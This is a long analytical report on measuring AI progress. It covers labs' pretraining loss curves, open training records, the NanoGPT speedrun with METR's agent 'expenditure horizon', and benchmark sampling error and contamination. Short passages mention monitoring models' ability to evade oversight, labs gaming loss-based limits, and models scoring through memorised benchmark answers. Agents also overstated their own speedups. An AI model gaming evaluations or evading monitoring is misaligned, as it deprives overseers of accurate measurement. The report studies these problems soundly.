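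The same formula gives a rough estimate of the growth itself. The exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues published with Chinchilla imply a γ of about 0.15, which would mean that the effective compute of OpenAI's base models grew 1.4-fold a year before the break and 32-fold a year after it. Both rates are odd, given that OpenAI's spending on computation has been growing about threefold a year and Ho and colleagues estimated that efficiency grew 2.8-fold a year. If a lab used both gains to build larger and better base models, their effective compute would grow about 8.4-fold a year.

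The oddity mostly disappears over the whole period since GPT-4. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 21 times the effective compute in this illustration, or 2.3-fold growth a year from March 2023 to November 2026. OpenAI's base models would then have improved more slowly than its resources allowed, even with the steep fall included. This looks more like OpenAI catching up with the old trend than exceeding it. But the result depends heavily on γ. If γ were 0.05, the same fall in loss would take about 9,000 times the effective compute, or 12-fold growth a year. OpenAI could settle the matter with the small training runs it uses to fit its own scaling laws.

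### What could have caused the break

AI may have sped up OpenAI's research, and there is some evidence that it has done so at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have been advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably explains most of the increase. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR cautions that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. In any case, a doubling is far too small to account for a fall in loss that is seven times as steep, or even four times.

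The timing also counts against this explanation. OpenAI must have settled the training recipes for the models it released in early 2026 some months earlier, when its coding agents were weaker. Pachocki puts the largest effect in the future, writing that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. This suggests that he does not think one caused the drop in 2026.

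The shape of the curve fits better with gw's suggestion that OpenAI fixed long-standing problems with pretraining and then applied a two-year backlog of human research at once. This would also produce a drop of about the right size, without AI or anyone else having accelerated research. At Ho and colleagues' rate, two years of efficiency gains multiply to 7.8-fold. In the illustration above, this alone would lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.79, and also tripling the computation would lower it to 0.75.

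Labs can evidently accumulate gains of this size. Magic, an AI company with far fewer chips than the leading labs, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its recipe is more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight base models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Magic matched one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $0.5 million. It then used ten times as much computation, for about $4 million, to train a model with better perplexity than any open base model. Magic compared its models only with open ones, and it may have had help from AI agents. Still, if a company that size could make such improvements, OpenAI could easily have accumulated some that it had not yet combined in a large run.

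The next few models will help show whether the progress comes from a backlog, which would eventually run out, or is driven by AI itself, in which case it should continue or speed up. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's internal model, so loss was still falling in November.

Larger training runs could have produced the same break without any new methods, since the 21-fold increase in effective compute in the illustration could come entirely from more computation. GPT-4.5 shows that OpenAI could reach a much lower loss a year before the break by training a larger model. The company then returned to smaller base models and concentrated on reinforcement learning. When a company with growing data centres resumes large runs after a period of smaller ones, its loss drops suddenly even if its methods have improved at a constant pace. METR had the figures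 to rule out this cause at Anthropic, but OpenAI has not published the figures needed for the same check.

The philosopher Toby Ord, cited in Don't Worry About the Vase, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. A small test set makes each loss less certain, but all the models are tested on the same text. A few files that are unusually hard to predict would raise every model's loss and leave the differences between models fairly stable. Chance could change one model's loss slightly, but it is unlikely to produce a fall of more than 0.1 across a series of releases.

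A change of tokenizer is a more serious possibility. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then switched to a larger one, o200k, for GPT-4o. It is unclear whether the published losses are corrected for this. A larger vocabulary usually cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, and longer tokens are harder to predict. If o200k tokens were 5% longer on OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.861 with the old tokenizer. GPT-4o would then have improved on GPT-4 by about 0.05, even though the published losses show almost no change. This would make the early part of the curve steeper and the break smaller, but it would not explain why the loss fell in 2026. For a tokenizer change to produce that fall, from 0.90 to 0.76, OpenAI would have needed to switch again, to a tokenizer that cut the code into 18% more tokens.

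Ord also objected that recent models train more on code, so a test on code exaggerates their general progress. Ivanov tested this indirectly in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* by measuring the losses of open models on code, web text and a mixture of other material. The losses on the three kinds of text correlated strongly, and the choice of text made little difference to the conclusions. This weakens the objection, but OpenAI's test uses code from a single company. OpenAI's newer models may have trained on more code in the same style, or on later versions of the same programs, which would lower their loss on this test more than on other code.

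A backlog together with larger runs is the explanation that requires the fewest assumptions. AI assistance probably contributed something, and an artefact may have distorted the size of the break. To test these explanations, outsiders would need each model's training computation and the date its pretraining ended. They would also need the losses of an old and a new recipe trained with the same small budget, which would separate the effect of better methods from that of larger runs. Knowing the size of the test set and each model's tokenizer would settle most of the doubts about measurement, and OpenAI could publish both with almost no harm to its competitive position. Cotra also hoped that other companies would publish their losses, because a cause specific to one lab should not affect the others' losses.

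### Anthropic's loss curve

Anthropic published its pretraining loss twelve days after OpenAI's post. Its loss also falls over time. According to Techkoll, METR thinks the fall appears to have sped up in 2026, though less clearly than at OpenAI. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

If AI-assisted research were the main cause of OpenAI's break, Anthropic should have a break at least as clear, since METR found signs of such assistance there. The steady fall in Anthropic's loss before 2026 also suggests that a leading lab could keep improving its base models while OpenAI's did not improve. Both points favour a cause specific to OpenAI. But both companies' losses began to fall faster in the same year, so the two changes may also share a cause, such as new chips or some help from AI.

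Kaplan compared the loss curve with Anthropic's scores on a capability index. Changes in the scores did not match changes in the loss. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss but index scores of 130, 133 and 140. According to Kaplan, large-scale reinforcement learning made models much more capable with almost no change in loss.

### What loss misses

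OpenAI's models show the same thing more strongly. These are the values that oaoage gives:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the pretraining loss changed by 0.002, while the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 22 points. The leading models gain about 16.6 points a year, according to the trend that Ivanov cites, so 22 points equal about 16 months of progress. The loss reflected almost none of that progress, and it was also a misleading guide to GPT-4.5, which had the lowest loss of the four models but scored 12 points below o3.

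This does not make loss useless for predicting capability. The four models differ enormously in their later training, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are not reasoning models at all. Ivanov compared models that are more alike: 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted the formula

index score = p − q × loss + s × release date

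where *p*, *q* and *s* are constants and the loss is in a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer. Loss and date together accounted for 90% of the variation in the scores. The constant *s* came out at 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. In other words, a model with the same pretraining loss as one from the year before could expect to score about 7 points more. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so a little over half of their pace (52%, with an interval of 35% to 75%) could have occurred without any improvement in loss.

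The 90% is for loss and date together, not for loss alone. Predicting scores across models that range from very small to very large is also easier than ranking a few leading models that are close to each other. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the study leaves out the step from ordinary to reasoning models, where loss failed most clearly. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading labs' closed models.

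The two measures also give different dates for when OpenAI's progress sped up. On the capability index, nostalgebraist places the change in 2024, when the company's reasoning models arrived. The loss curve has a break in February 2026, when neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's capability index has one. Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. They think a model's benchmark scores depend both on the quality of its base model and on how well it uses additional output tokens, for example to reason at length. The balance between the two has varied over time in OpenAI's models. Since the indices let models use output tokens flexibly, using them better can raise scores while the loss hardly changes.

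METR presents this as a hypothesis, and its notes go through less review than its reports. The hypothesis can be checked against scores on tests that allow only short answers. If OpenAI mainly improved the use of output tokens in 2024 and 2025 and the base models in 2026, these scores should have risen slowly at first and faster in 2026. If they also show no break, either the better base models have not yet led to a comparable gain in ability, or the break in the loss is partly an artefact.

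### Why the two labs' losses are not comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own code. If Anthropic's loss were lower, its model might predict better, its code might be more repetitive, or its tokenizer might cut the code into smaller pieces. Only the tokenizer's effect is easy to remove, by dividing the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, because the number of bytes is the same for every model.

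The loss in nats (the unit that results from natural logarithms) times the number of tokens gives the total loss for the text. Dividing by ln 2 converts nats into bits, and dividing by the number of bytes gives

bits per byte = loss in nats per token / (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Suppose that model A has a loss of 0.90 per token and its tokens average 3.6 bytes, while model B has a loss of 0.98 and its tokens average 4.2 bytes. A's loss is 0.90/(0.693 × 3.6) = 0.361 bits per byte and B's is 0.98/(0.693 × 4.2) = 0.337, so B predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. The difference is large enough to matter. Used as compressors, A would shrink a megabyte of this text to about 45 kilobytes and B to about 42. A's loss per token is lower only because A splits the text into more tokens, each of which is easier to predict.

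Bits per byte does not correct for differences in the text or in the format of the test. A model will predict the next token of a program better when given the previous 100,000 tokens than when given only 1,000, because programs repeat the names of their variables and functions. The result can also change if a lab joins short files into long ones or adds a heading that identifies the programming language.

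The levels of the two curves are not comparable, and their slopes are only partly comparable. According to oaoage, Kaplan's article treats the slopes as comparable. By the formula for the yearly fall, the slope is proportional to L − E, the part of the loss that a better model can still remove. If one lab's test text has twice as much removable loss as the other's, its curve will be twice as steep for the same progress. The ratio of two slopes at the same lab, such as METR's 7.1, is safer because most of this effect cancels out.

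### What a shared test would need

Labs could make their losses comparable by testing their base models on the same text, in the same format, and reporting bits per byte. The text should be of several kinds and come from outside the labs, since a model may have learned its own developer's habits. Ivanov used nine data sets in three groups, and the results for individual sets agreed less well than those for the groups.

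The text would have to be secret, or at least new. A model can memorise a text that occurs in its training data, and its loss on that text then reflects how well it remembers the text rather than how well it predicts. Ivanov avoided this by using only text from after every model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end. Later models may train on the text once it is public, so a series that runs for years needs either a secret text or new text for every round. Each new batch is a little easier or harder than the one before, and retesting a few old models on it would show by how much. Copyright is another obstacle, and it prevented Ivanov from publishing the collected text with the code.

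Testers could also check for contamination directly by pairing each text with a newer one by the same author on the same subject. A model has probably trained on the older texts if it predicts them much better than the newer ones and models built before any of the texts were written do not.

The hardest part is finding a tester every lab trusts. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their current base models to the public, so an outsider cannot submit the text and read off the probabilities. If a lab runs the test itself, it sees the text and could train its next model on it. If an outsider runs the test, the lab has to give them access to an unreleased base model, which is among the most valuable things it owns. A tester who works inside each lab, brings the text and leaves with only one number per model would limit both risks. Without such an arrangement, losses are useful mainly for tracking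 one lab over time.

### Loss as a limit on development

Pachocki published the losses partly to support a proposal for shared limits, defined by loss together with other metrics. Each lab would promise to stop at a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring how its AI systems behave. Labs would then have a reason to make their losses look high, which is easy to do without making a model less capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains a Z, but it can be arbitrarily capable. Less obviously, a lab could leave much of the code out of pretraining and teach it to the model after the official measurement. Published losses would therefore become a less reliable record of progress once limits depended on them.

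Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A limit on loss would also have an advantage over a limit on computation. A METR employee quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase points out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from compute efficiency, which a limit on computation would miss. But Kaplan sees three drawbacks. Loss does not register the gains from reinforcement learning, labs can shift it by changing how they organise training or format the test, and a limit on it would push development towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. If Ivanov's result applies to the leading labs, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, and would probably slow it less than that, since labs would move staff and computation to the kinds of training that the cap does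 not cover.

Kaplan proposes tracking several measures together: general capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic intends to share data on these measures with OpenAI and others, and to keep working with outside evaluators who audit the labs. Kaplan admits that the evidence from these measures is still preliminary and circumstantial.

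## Open training runs as a substitute for lab records

Open projects publish nearly everything about their training runs, including the computation used for each model, which is missing from OpenAI's loss data. Their models are weaker than those of the leading labs, but their records show in detail how developers improved the models.

### Model families with published records

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) separates open-weight models from open-source models, whose developers also release the training data and code. Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek have open weights only. Outsiders can measure such a model's loss if the developer releases its base version, but they can't repeat its training.

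In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, an open-source family of models for studying training. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all learned from the same text in the same order. EleutherAI also published 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each model. Researchers used these to find when a model's accuracy on trivia and arithmetic questions began to depend on how often the relevant terms occurred in its training data. In models with at least 2.8 billion parameters, the dependence appeared after about 65,000 of 143,000 training steps, while smaller models hardly showed it. Researchers could not have determined the timing from finished models, and would have missed the effect if they had studied only small ones.

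Newer model families have records covering more of the training process. The nonprofit institute Ai2 released Olmo 3, in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, with its full training data, code, checkpoints and logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*. The family includes reasoning models, so these records also cover the later stages of training.

Marin, a project that began at Stanford University in 2024, publishes its training runs while they are in progress. Its newest model is a mixture of experts, with 535 billion parameters but only 23 billion used on any one token. Pretraining on 18 trillion tokens ended on 5 November 2026 and took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by the 6*ND* rule, a quarter of what Magic calculates for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that the nonprofit running the project releases the weights,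 checkpoints, data recipe and code. Marin also published the results of just over 1,000 small runs that it used to choose its data mixture, as described in Held's *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (2026).

The records include things that went wrong. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a small test in which the researchers changed only the learning rate of the embedding, the part of the network that turns tokens into numbers. At the original rate, the largest spike in the gradient (the size of the correction to the parameters) was about 6 times the median. When they raised the rate by 20%, the largest spike was about 60 times the median, and at 40% it was about 700 times. The team changed how it trained the embedding before starting the large run. Closed labs presumably make many such discoveries, but outsiders can't see them in the finished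 models.

Marin reports that the loss of an earlier model, with 32 billion parameters, had many more sudden jumps than that of a smaller predecessor, and the team changed the architecture partway through training. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the records also revealed benchmark questions in the data for the final phase and a fault in how the software shuffled the data. Someone who knew only the final score and the total computation would have measured the combined efficiency of several recipes, including the repairs.

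Marin registers a forecast of the final loss before each large run. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that scaling laws from the Delphi models, an earlier Marin family, can predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. A later model with 129 billion parameters finished within 1% of its forecast. These errors are larger when measured in compute, because a slightly lower loss can take much more computation. If a third of the loss is removable and γ is 0.15, a 1% error in loss corresponds to about 20% in effective compute, and a 0.2% error to about 4%. Even 20% is small compared with most estimates of a year's gain in efficiency.

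In theory, the 129-billion-parameter model was 6.7 times as fast to train as the Delphi recipe, but it was only 3.6 times as fast on the chips Marin had, because the new design used them less efficiently. Closed labs almost never give outsiders both figures.

*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that Marin's Snowball model beats its earlier 32-billion-parameter model with a tenth of the computation, on the benchmarks Marin chose for the earlier model's launch. That is at least a tenfold gain in efficiency in about a year. But Snowball uses different data as well as a different design, and Marin could borrow from everything others had published in the meantime.

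### Patel and Han's retraining experiment

Patel and Han combined old and new recipes with old and new data sets, choosing one of each per year. A recipe includes the architecture, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The data sets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a far larger and more carefully filtered collection. They trained all 49 combinations with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs each, and measured how performance grows with computation at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

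They compared these models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because loss on a fixed text would favor models trained on similar text. They used loss only to find the best model size for each compute budget, and then compared models of that size. To measure efficiency gains, they looked for the smallest budget at which a newer data set or recipe matched an older one's score. Every model had the same tokenizer and read passages of the same length, so neither could affect the result.

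Over the six years, the 12.0-fold gain from better data works out to 1.51-fold a year, and the 3.7-fold gain from better recipes to 1.24-fold a year. Changing both gave 1.57-fold a year, with an error range of 1.49 to 1.65. That compounds to about 15-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains gives 44-fold, which suggests that the two kinds of improvement overlap considerably when measured in computation. Patel and Han, however, consider the gains mostly independent, because adding one effect for the recipe and one for the data accounts for 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. Each of those scores comes from a single run at a single budget.

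The result is far below Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold a year, which would compound to about 480-fold over the same six years. Patel and Han give several reasons. Some improvements help only in large models or with long texts. They used the same tokenizer throughout, which excludes progress in tokenizers, and their measure doesn't cover methods that make a finished model cheaper to run. They picked representative recipes rather than the best of each year. Most of their data sets are filtered versions of the same web crawl, so the experiment leaves out text that labs buy, commission from experts or generate with other models. These limits make their estimate too low for the field as a whole.

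The choice of benchmarks also matters. The Pile, which includes medical papers, legal opinions and computer code, ranked below the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. A programming test might well have reversed the order.

Their finding that data matter more than recipes may not hold for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits unusually from careful filtering. A large model can make use of poorer text, and it needs so much text that strict filtering would mean repeating the same documents dozens of times in training. Recipes probably matter more than the 3.7-fold gain suggests, because much of the work on them, such as the repairs at Marin, has gone into keeping large runs from breaking down. A run of 10¹⁹ FLOPs is too small to need most of that work.

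### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a language model of about 124 million parameters as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips, until its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. Contributors must use the same data but can change the training recipe. Each record comes with its code and usually an explanation. Thirty-six contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

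That is about 6.5-fold a year, but the field as a whole did not improve that fast. The contest began with an old design, and contributors could apply what others had published since, so Gundlach spreads the gain over the years since GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and gets 1.6-fold a year. Almost all of the gain came from doing less arithmetic. Making better use of the chips contributed only about 1.1-fold, though the starting code already used them well.

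METR used an AI model to help classify all 77 records by the depth and origin of the idea behind each. Depth has four levels: shallow (such as upgrading a software library), moderate, deep, and breakthrough (new research that others adopted widely). An idea counts as imported if it came directly from a paper or a library, adapted if a contributor changed it significantly, and invented if it began in the contest.

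Imported ideas account for a 6.7-fold speedup, adapted ones for 3.0-fold and invented ones for 1.6-fold. Imports therefore account for a little over half of the total speedup on a logarithmic scale. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. Shallow and moderate ideas together produced about a 21-fold speedup, out of 31-fold overall. One record made training 30% faster just by switching to a newly released software tool.

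The official history credits four of the records to AI agents, each with a human co-contributor. METR rated none of the four as deep. One agent, however, found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Recent human records are not obviously deeper, so these four cases can't show that agents have shallower ideas. Nobody outside the teams knows how much computation the agents used, how closely people directed them, or how many attempts failed first.

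### The expenditure horizon

To compare agents and people at equal cost, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent is the cheaper researcher. If *a*(*x*) is the percentage speedup an agent achieves for *x* dollars, and *c* is the cost of a 1% speedup in human labour, the horizon *H* is the amount at which

a(H) = H / c

For example, an agent might gain 1% with its first $1,000 and nothing after that. If *c* is $2,500, its horizon is $2,500, because a person would have to spend that much to catch up. Unlike METR's time horizon, which measures whether a model completes tasks of a given length, this measure counts partial gains and includes the cost of experiments. It works only while agents run out of ideas sooner than people do, because an agent that never fell behind would have no horizon.

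METR estimated *c* by interviewing two prolific contributors. They had spent 142 hours on six records with a combined speedup of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. An AI model's estimates of the effort behind the records, based on their code and discussions, gave about 10 hours per 1%. These estimates were 37% too low for the six records, and correcting for this gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. This cost has stayed about the same since early 2025, although one would expect good ideas to become harder to find.

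METR then had agents based on six AI models start from the code of record 78, which trains the network in about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and run experiments on 32 H100 chips. The experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs.

The agents' own scores overstated their progress. Training time varies slightly from run to run, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will keep some that were fast only by chance. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants. If that many equally good versions each had a typical measurement error of 0.2%, the best would look about 0.6% faster than it was. METR therefore reran every apparent improvement more than 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, which left them with a horizon of zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the largest speedup,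 about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted only changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The rejected changes included a rule for stopping training as soon as the loss reached the target.

The horizons also depend heavily on the assumed cost of human labour:

| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
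|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost changes the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120, and at the lowest cost GPT-5.5 has the longer horizon. The speedups of 1.5% and 1% are more trustworthy because they don't depend on the assumed cost.

METR's highest main estimate, $3,300, is only about 1% of the $250,000 worth of labour people had put into the contest. METR concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on the contest. But The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the test left out newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5, so current agents may do considerably better.

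### From small runs to the leading labs

Marin's forecasts show that small runs can predict a large one when the recipe and data stay the same. Using small runs to estimate progress at the leading labs would also require the difference between an old and a new recipe to carry over to large runs, and it often doesn't. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, fitted a scaling law to small models, and it led developers to train large models on too little data. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the error to the models' small size, parameters the law left out, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Kaplan's rule and the later Chinchilla rule are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested, and their efficiency diverges only in larger runs.

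Small training runs can make progress look too slow, because they miss methods that help only with more computation, or too fast, because some tricks work only in small models. Magic found that many changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones, so it tests each change on three models spanning a hundredfold range of computation and keeps it only if the trend suggests that it will help at full size. Gundlach found that the speedrun's gains look similar in models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, though slightly larger in the smaller models. This is reassuring, although even a model with 1.5 billion parameters is still tiny.

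The missed gains probably matter more. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold at the scale of notable models in 2023, but only about 155-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Patel and Han's largest runs are about a million times smaller than DeepSeek V4 Pro's training run, so their figure of 1.57-fold a year is better read as a low estimate for the labs than as a central one.

For some questions, though, the full gain at large scale is too high a figure. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks how fast AI could improve itself if the supply of chips hardly grew. In an invented example, a lab trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old recipe would have needed 10²⁶ to match the new model, so the gain appears to be 3.3-fold. But if the lab had used the new recipe with only 10²⁵ FLOPs,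 the old one might have matched the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of 2.5-fold. Davidson's question calls for the 2.5-fold figure, because the rest of the apparent gain came from having more computation. Public experiments at 10¹⁹ FLOPs also hold computation constant, but at far too low a level. Davidson expects the correction to be small if labs measure their progress every few months, and asks them to publish the data needed to calculate it.

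Scale can also affect results on some benchmarks more than others. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 models with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs and found that the gaps between the models' results on different test sets changed as the models grew. An efficiency gain measured on one set of questions may therefore shrink or grow on another set in larger models.

Leaving out failures makes research look easier than it is. One speedrun contributor spent 25 hours on a record, about 20 of them on ideas that mostly failed. METR's interviews cover that time, but not the work of people who never set a record or of the researchers whose papers contributors borrowed from. The human cost of a 1% speedup is therefore probably above $2,500, and using a higher figure would make the agents' horizons longer. METR also included every chip-hour in the agents' cost but left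 computation out of the human cost, which again makes the horizons look too short. Unreported failures have the opposite effect for the four records credited to agents, because they make the agents look more productive.

If a lab has trained its models on the speedrun, the models' results will overstate how well they do research on new problems. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they do this. METR discarded an earlier set of runs that began at record 12, because Opus 4.7 openly applied later records from memory. In the runs from record 78, no model showed knowledge of later records, but the models could still have been trained on the speedrun. On the other hand, record 78 already included work by other agents, so some of the gains that agents find easily had already been made. METR also tested only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than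 either alone.

The contest is also unusually convenient for agents, because a run takes under two minutes and produces one number to improve. Testing an idea for a frontier model can cost millions of dollars. In this respect, the speedrun probably overstates how much agents could contribute to pretraining at a lab.

If labs' secret data and methods improve faster than public ones, public estimates of progress are too low. Magic's tenfold advantage over open models shows how large a private lead can be, but a constant lead doesn't change the yearly rate of progress. The speedrun contest and large models share some methods. The optimizer Muon, for example, began with the third speedrun record, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 and Marin's 535-billion-parameter model use it.

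Reinforcement learning is harder to study in the open, and neither the speedrun nor Patel and Han's experiment covers it. Feuer writes that very little high-quality data for it is public, and that some small labs buy closed data sets from brokers instead. By Marin's own evaluation, Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

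## When a public benchmark score can be used to measure a trend

Anyone can test a released model, so benchmarks cover the later stages of the leading labs' training, which open training runs mostly miss. But scores can measure a trend only if the models answered the same questions, and if testers know the harness and the budget (how much computation or money a model could spend) and keep both constant. The benchmark must also have enough questions to support the conclusions people draw from differences in scores, and the best models must still score well below the maximum. In 2026, SWE-bench Verified, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath, three of the best-known benchmarks, each failed to meet at least one of these conditions.

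### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all those its makers could have asked, so every score is partly luck. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical size of this luck, is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error of a 70% score on 100 questions is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points. On 1,000 questions it is about 1.4 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 70% on 100 questions is compatible with a true level from 61% to 79%. The difference between two models' scores is more uncertain than either score, because both have sampling error. If both models score around 70%, they must differ by about 13 points on 100 questions, or 4 points on 1,000, for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

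The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 problems, rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The standard error of that gain is 2.6 points, so the true gain could be from 1 to 11 points. That is 2 to 22 points a year, too wide a range to show whether progress is speeding up.

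Testers can reduce the error by comparing two models question by question. If *b* is the number of questions only the newer model solved and *c* the number only the older one solved, the standard error of the difference in score is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

Suppose an older model solves 70 of 100 questions. A newer one solves eight that the older one missed and misses two that the older one solved, so it scores 76. The standard error of the six-point gain is then 3.1 points, compared with 6.3 if each model had answered a different set of 100 questions. Outsiders can calculate the 3.1-point error only if testers publish each model's result on every question, and many publish only the total.

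A model's results also vary from one attempt to the next. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 research-level mathematics problems in each of two runs, but only four of the six were the same.

### Contamination and faulty grading

Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI built the set in 2024 from an older benchmark. It had three experts review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on the set and asked other developers to do the same.

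OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw was a test that accepts only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests require a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses a different name fails. Other tests check for functionality that is not in the description. One original repair fixed three bugs, and its tests cover all three, but the description given to the model includes only one.

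The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, so the leader, at 80.9%, had only about three points left to gain unless it remembered answers to the flawed ones. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the field's progress in half a year. In one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a setting that the tests require but the description does not explicitly ask for. The model's information about this setting came from the release notes of a later version of the software.

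To find out how widespread this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the task for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a problem's identification number. This proves that the models had been exposed to some of the problems, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to their scores.

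The effect on a trend depends on whether exposure grows. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the questions and solves a share *a* of the rest by skill, then

score = m + (1 − m) × a

With *a* fixed at 60%, raising *m* from 0 to 20% lifts the score from 60% to 68%, which looks like progress although the model is no more skilled. If *m* stays the same from one model to the next, scores are too high but still rise when skill does.

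OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases there, and no model reproduced a complete repair. The part of the benchmark that OpenAI reports results on is also public, so this advantage may not last.

Unpublished questions can also have wrong answers. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of several hundred very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. A month later it released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Scores on the two versions don't belong in one series unless someone retests the earlier models on the new version.

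Errors like these take a lot of work to prevent, since a typical problem in the hardest tier takes a specialist hours and some take days. Ordinary people can check easier tests. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the makers of ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved.

### The harness

ARC-AGI-3, from the same organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The model's score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it.

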